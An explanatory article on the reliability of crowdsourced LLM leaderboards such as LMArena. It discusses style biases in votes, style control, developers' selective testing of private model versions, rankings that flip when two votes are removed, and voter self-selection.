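Short conversations may partly reflect how people use AI assistants. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations, with an average of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. The median was 1 in two older collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. People probably share their more interesting chats, so the conversation lengths in ShareChat may not be typical either.

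Since May 2025, visitors to LMArena have also been able to continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and shows both the winning reply as part of the history. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead gets the previous reply from its own side. About 30% of the votes came from these later rounds, and one session reached 118 votes.

Later rounds have more history, but several models wrote it, as in a per-turn comparison. Here, the two competing models also change after every vote.

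These votes also favour different models. When LMArena added them to the first votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate dropped much less from the first round to the second if another Gemini model had written the winning first-round reply. LMArena suggests that Gemini models perform better when continuing from one another's text. Or visitors who have just voted for a Gemini answer may like that style and vote for it again.

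Collecting more first votes would not show which ranking is better for long conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's replies in a conversation with its own replies to equivalent single-message requests, and concludes that multi-turn ability is distinct from single-turn ability.

### Length, bold text and other matters of style

Crowdworkers who compared two BlenderBot versions side by side favoured the one with longer replies. Voters on public sites also tend to favour longer replies, and they have some preferences about layout. Zilinskas and colleagues measured several properties of each answer at the time of the vote and added them to a Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how much a model's odds of winning rise when its answer, relative to its opponent's, has one standard deviation more of a property than usual.

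| Property | Votes after one user message | Votes after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Varied vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% |

A 15.8% increase in the odds raises a win rate of 50% to 53.7%. Bold text and headings had a significantly weaker association with votes in longer conversations, while the changes for length and vocabulary could be due to chance. People who have read several answers may care less about layout. Zilinskas and colleagues do not treat the difference as an effect of conversation length, because users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different tastes or tasks.

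A correction known as *style control* uses the same kind of model. The chance of winning depends on the gap between two models' scores plus a term for each difference in style:

log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *c* × (difference in length) + *d* × (difference in bold text) + …

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores on a logarithmic scale. The program estimates the scores, *c* and *d* together from all the votes. The scores then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. The ranking changed when LMArena introduced this correction in August 2024. Arena has since added a similar control for emotional tone.

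On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The corrected list may be more convincing to readers who expect GPT-5.3 to be the strongest model. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for better evidence by comparing rankings from the votes with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many automatic tests. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.72 before correcting for formatting and 0.70 afterwards, a difference well within chance. The correction didn't reliably improve agreement with six other tests either. All these tests measure skill at set tasks, so they can't show which ranking better reflects the experience of a conversation.

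As in the BlenderBot experiment, part of the preference for length may reflect a real benefit, and style control removes that part along with any preference for padding. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more bold text is associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning a vote overall, with an uncertainty range of 8.8% to 13.6%. More votes would narrow the range but wouldn't show whether the bold text itself caused the difference. Researchers could test this by showing visitors the same answer with and without bold text.

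An 11.0% increase in the odds corresponds to about 18 points on the Arena scale, where only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the November 2026 ranking. The comparison is rough because the 11.0% figure comes from a different site with mostly French-speaking users.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can influence a ranking by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on about two million Arena contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under assumed names. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company could compare the versions' scores and publish only the best.

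Picking the highest of several uncertain scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if all the versions tested are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Singh's team also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. Those versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

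LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, as they should. It also objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release.

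The two estimates mostly measure different things. After 3,000 votes in even contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally uncertain scores will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. That is about 14 points, or somewhat less if some votes are ties, which is close to LMArena's figure. The simulated gain of 50 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would not produce that much variation after thousands of votes, but real differences between versions could.

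New votes remove an advantage due to luck but not one due to real differences between versions. LMArena argues that the latter should remain, because helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. This is reasonable if voters reward what users need. But a company that selects among 27 versions by their votes also selects for whatever else voters like, such as confident prose or bold text, which a rival that enters only one version can't do.

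LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because the critics objected to exactly this ability to pick one model and leave the other scores unpublished.

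The model that people vote on may not be the one available to the public. Meta's LMArena entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Developers can train on the prompts they receive, and Singh and colleagues tested the effect of doing so. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built to resemble the site. LMArena objected that a language model judges that test, so the result does not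 show how much the model would gain among human voters.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The site sells evaluations to AI developers, and this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Two votes that decided first place

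Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped first and second place.

The top two models were versions of GPT-4. In the two deleted votes, the second-place version had lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because a loss that had a 10% chance under the Bradley–Terry model lowers a score nearly twice as much as a loss in an even contest.

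Huang and colleagues searched for the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and deleting two at random would almost never matter. The top models were practically tied, so the sensible reading was that the data did not show which was better, but a leaderboard still shows readers a first and a second place. LMArena also publishes ranks that account for statistical uncertainty, and Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model no longer held first place alone in those ranks too.

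The most robust ranking Huang and colleagues tested came from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written multi-turn questions with expert judges. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. The researchers suggest that the expert judges and the quality of the questions made the ranking more robust. However, it included only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when its top two models are further apart.

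Public votes may also be harder to predict than expert ones. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, trained a program to predict the verdicts of five language models and compared its choices with those of people. Leaving out ties, it agreed with 92% of the expert judgments on MT-bench but only 81% of the public votes from Chatbot Arena. Careless voting could explain the gap, but so could questions on which reasonable people differ.

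People can also manipulate the rankings on an open site. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks.

### Who votes, and what more votes can change

Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. If two models are about equally good, the rating gap between them is uncertain by about 22 points either way after 1,000 decisive votes, and by about 2 after 100,000. This calculation assumes independent votes, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data don't identify voters and that one person may have cast many votes.

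LMArena reports that it collected around 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or 2.8 per address. If two votes from the same address had a correlation of 0.2 and every address voted equally often, the design effect would be about 1.4. The resulting loss of information would matter little for a large site, though a few very active voters could make it greater.

Self-selection biases the result rather than adding random noise. People visit a voting site to try language models, and they bring their own questions. In LMArena's data from 2025, about a quarter of the prompts concerned coding and slightly more than half were in English.

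Suppose 80% of a site's voters are programmers, who prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers B by the same margin. A will win 56% of the votes. If only 20% of the public are programmers, A would win 44% of the votes in a representative sample. A million votes would reduce the site's margin of error to 0.1 percentage points, but the site would still rank A first when B is the better choice for most people. The operator could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the public, but it would have to know which voters are programmers.
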